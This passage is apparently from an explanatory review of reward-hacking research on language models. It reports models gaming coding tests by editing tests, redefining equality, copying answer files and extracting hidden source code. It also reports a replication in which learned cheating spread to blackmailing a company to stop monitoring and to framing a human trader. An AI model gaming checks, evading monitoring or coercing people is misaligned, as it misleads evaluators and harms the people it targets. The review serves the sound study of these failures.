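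*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also trained a model against deliberately weakened checkers while an exact checker recorded the true score. Training against one of the weakened checkers led to a lower true score than training with exact rewards in every repeated run, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them.

Zhang may have found no such growth because the loophole was of a different type. Listing the trains works on every task, so each success makes the same trick more likely on the next one, whereas a wrong program that happens to pass three tests usually helps with only one task. In the largest group of errors in Zhang's audit, all 55 wrong programs were different.

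### Cheating on coding tests

Some general tricks also work on programming tasks. When Zhong and colleagues gave models contradictory tests, the models edited the tests, wrote code for the exact inputs being tested, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. Some programs counted how many times the test had called them and changed their answers accordingly.

These models were already trained, but Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) measured the effect of training itself in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on programming tasks with loopholes, then gave it new tasks with contradictory tests. Training raised its cheating rate from 3% to 38%. Versions that had first learned written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to cheat. An extra reward for following the rules did not reduce the cheating.

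A comparison of two DeepSeek models is consistent with this. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on office-like tasks that they could solve honestly but that also contained shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples after its first stage of training, took a shortcut in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%, the highest rate among the 13 models. Both started from the same network, but everything in their later training differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a shortcut in these tests, so a current model doesn't inevitably have a high rate.

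In one of these tasks, a model had to search a large log file for certain entries. OpenAI's o3 found a file in a nearby folder that contained the answers and copied them. When Thaman removed access to that folder, o3 solved the task honestly. Across the benchmark, such changes cut the rate of shortcuts by 88%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed just as many tasks.

Zhong and colleagues also tested ways to reduce cheating. Hiding the tests reduced it to almost zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, fair tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but not from cheating in other ways. Letting models stop and report that a task was faulty reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

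### Whether learned cheating spreads

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, such as by sabotaging safety research. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end.

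The researchers then tested the model in staged situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor the model. In another, it could frame a human trader for breaking the rules, which would lead the firm to expand its AI program. The model misbehaved more after training than before, but only in runs where it had learned to cheat.

Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable for these tasks kept the misbehavior from spreading. The model still cheated, but elsewhere it misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. One explanation is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to break rules in general. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model in advance that cheating was acceptable, using about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as useful to developers. When asked,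 its answers agreed with the documents, but after learning to cheat it misbehaved even more than models trained without them.

There are several reasons for caution. The training prompt described the possible tricks, and the tests were wrong, so the model could earn reward only by cheating. Another AI model judged much of the behaviour. Jose and Stastny also cite a different replication in which permission to cheat had no measurable benefit.

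Other evidence suggests a narrower spread. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family became more deceptive about its tools as it learned to cheat on tests, while a comparison model became less deceptive. However, the paper describes only some kinds of misbehaviour. The gpt-oss-20b model that Khursheed and colleagues trained cheated only slightly more on two other sets of tasks, one of which also involved programming. It is unclear whether the ordinary wrong programs in Zhang's experiment would cause any such spread, since they looked like honest attempts.

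### One model with three time horizons

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

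The result depends on how METR scores these attempts.

| How the score treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same answers give the model a time horizon more than 20 times as long under one scoring rule as under another. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three figures robust. They are unstable partly because, according to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more, so a few disputed results can change the estimate greatly. METR concluded from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

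The model was not trained on these scores, but if a developer used the most lenient rule as a reward, the model would receive the full reward for cheating.

### Tests that reject correct answers

Bad tests, rather than training with rewards, may cause some of the cheating. If a test rejects a correct program, an honest model earns 0 and a model that cheats earns 1, so the reward favours cheating however good the model is. Such tests are common. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of software repairs used for training. Two AI models looked for correct repairs that the tests would reject, and had to demonstrate each case by running the code. They reported this fault in 1,091 tasks (48%), and both models confirmed it in 963 of these.

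Benchmarks have the same problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites audits by OpenAI, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken and found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions. The coding agents in *EvilGenie* cheated far more often on ambiguous problems, and GPT-5 mostly stopped cheating on contradictory tests once it could report them. Both results suggest that models cheat less when they have a chance of succeeding honestly.

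Bad tests can't fully explain why agents take shortcuts. The shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* were optional, and the agents still often submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid.

Designers can repair some tests. The SWE-Gym audit attempted 588 repairs, mainly by adding the missing requirement to the task description without giving away the solution. Of these, 184 produced a task that passed when audited again. Stronger tests can also remove a loophole completely, as renaming the trains did.

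Even a perfect test of the finished program may not show how the model produced it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes agents that look up the original repair in a project's history instead of finding the fault. The copied repair is correct, so it passes every sound test. Designers can delete the history before training, but an agent may find the same information elsewhere, so they also have to monitor the agent as it works.
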